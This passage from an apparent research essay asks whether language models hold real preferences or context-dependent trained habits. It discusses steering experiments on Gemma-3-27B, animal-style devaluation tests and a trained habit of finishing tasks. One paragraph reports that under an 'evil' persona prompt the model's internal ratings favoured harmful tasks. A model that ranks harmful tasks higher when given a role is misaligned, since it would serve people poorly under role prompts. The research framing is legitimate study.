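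Others consider the word misleading. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, write that language models don't actually want anything, and that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on tests of how AI systems treat animal welfare, recommends speaking of habits that depend on context. It argues that training rewards a model for recognising what a situation calls for, so the model's behaviour in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

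This dispute is partly about words, but part of it is testable. A preference, in any useful sense, should influence behaviour in more than one setting, while a habit may depend on particular cues. Zhou and Ackerman's results favour habit as the explanation for apparent preferences between world events, and the post about their study proposes "no desires" as the default assumption. However, they tested whether a promised outcome motivates unrelated work. A person who loves crosswords might not write a better essay for the chance to do one, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model will stay with an activity once it has started.

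Evidence from inside models favours the first reading. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. When they strengthened the pattern for the first task and weakened it for the second, Gemma-3-27B chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they did the reverse, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. The intervention could also make the model choose a task that went against the character its prompt had assigned, which is hard to explain as obedience to the prompt.

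But when the prompt told the model to be evil, the pattern's ratings were higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. The model does seem to represent some tasks as better than others, but the ranking depends on the role it is playing. A persistence study should therefore repeat the sessions with several assigned characters. If a model stays with mathematics only when it is playing the default assistant, the result applies only to that character.

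In animal research, "habit" has a more exact meaning. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, researchers train an animal to act for an outcome and then make the outcome worthless. An animal acting for the outcome should stop, while one acting from habit should continue. A researcher could test a model the same way by announcing halfway through a reward session that coins no longer count. If the model keeps circling through the highest-paying room, it isn't doing so for the coins.

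The test is less clear for an activity with no outside reward. For example, the experimenter could tell a model solving a crossword that the program will delete the finished puzzle. A model that stops was probably working towards the finished puzzle. One that continues may have a habit of completing crosswords or may be drawn to solving them, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

### A trained habit of finishing

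Developers commonly reward models for completing tasks, so models are likely to develop a habit of finishing. Like ego involvement in people, this habit can sustain work without any interest in the activity. Ego-involved people tended to stop once they heard that they had done well. To test whether a model does the same, a researcher could interrupt a half-finished crossword with "These answers already meet the standard" in some sessions and a neutral message in others. If the model leaves much sooner after the approval, its persistence probably depended on reaching a standard.

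The comparison covers only behaviour. An ego-involved person feels pressure while working, but a model, whose rewards ended with training, may have no comparable state. It may also stop after approval simply because approval usually marks the end of a conversation. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* discusses a related distinction that some philosophers draw between genuine desires and compulsions. A trained urge to complete every list might be closer to a compulsion, but we can't tell from a count of turns.

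An inclination produced by training can still be intrinsic, because intrinsic motivation is defined by what an activity is for at the time, not by how the inclination arose. A person whose parents paid for every piano lesson and praised every recital may later play alone just for the sake of playing. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training by reward is what makes a system an agent, because such training responds to what the system's outputs achieve. That supports the idea that a trained system can have goals, but not that any particular activity is one of them.

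A trained model can also have tendencies that its developers did not reward. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained to say it was conscious, it acquired preferences that were not in the training data. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument. Nearly all their models most preferred to answer questions designed to draw out the kind of text models write when free to write anything, and developers have no obvious reason to reward that preference.

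A sceptic can answer that the models were simply already most likely to produce answers to these questions, which is close to what "habit" means. Wang and colleagues couldn't test where the preference came from because they had no access to the models before chat training. With an open model, a researcher could run the same free sessions on versions saved at several stages of training. If the model begins to complete crosswords, essays and sorting tasks alike at the stage where developers reward task completion, a general habit of finishing is the best explanation. That habit would not explain why a model came to stay longer with crosswords but not with sorting, if it could do both and training rewarded both equally.
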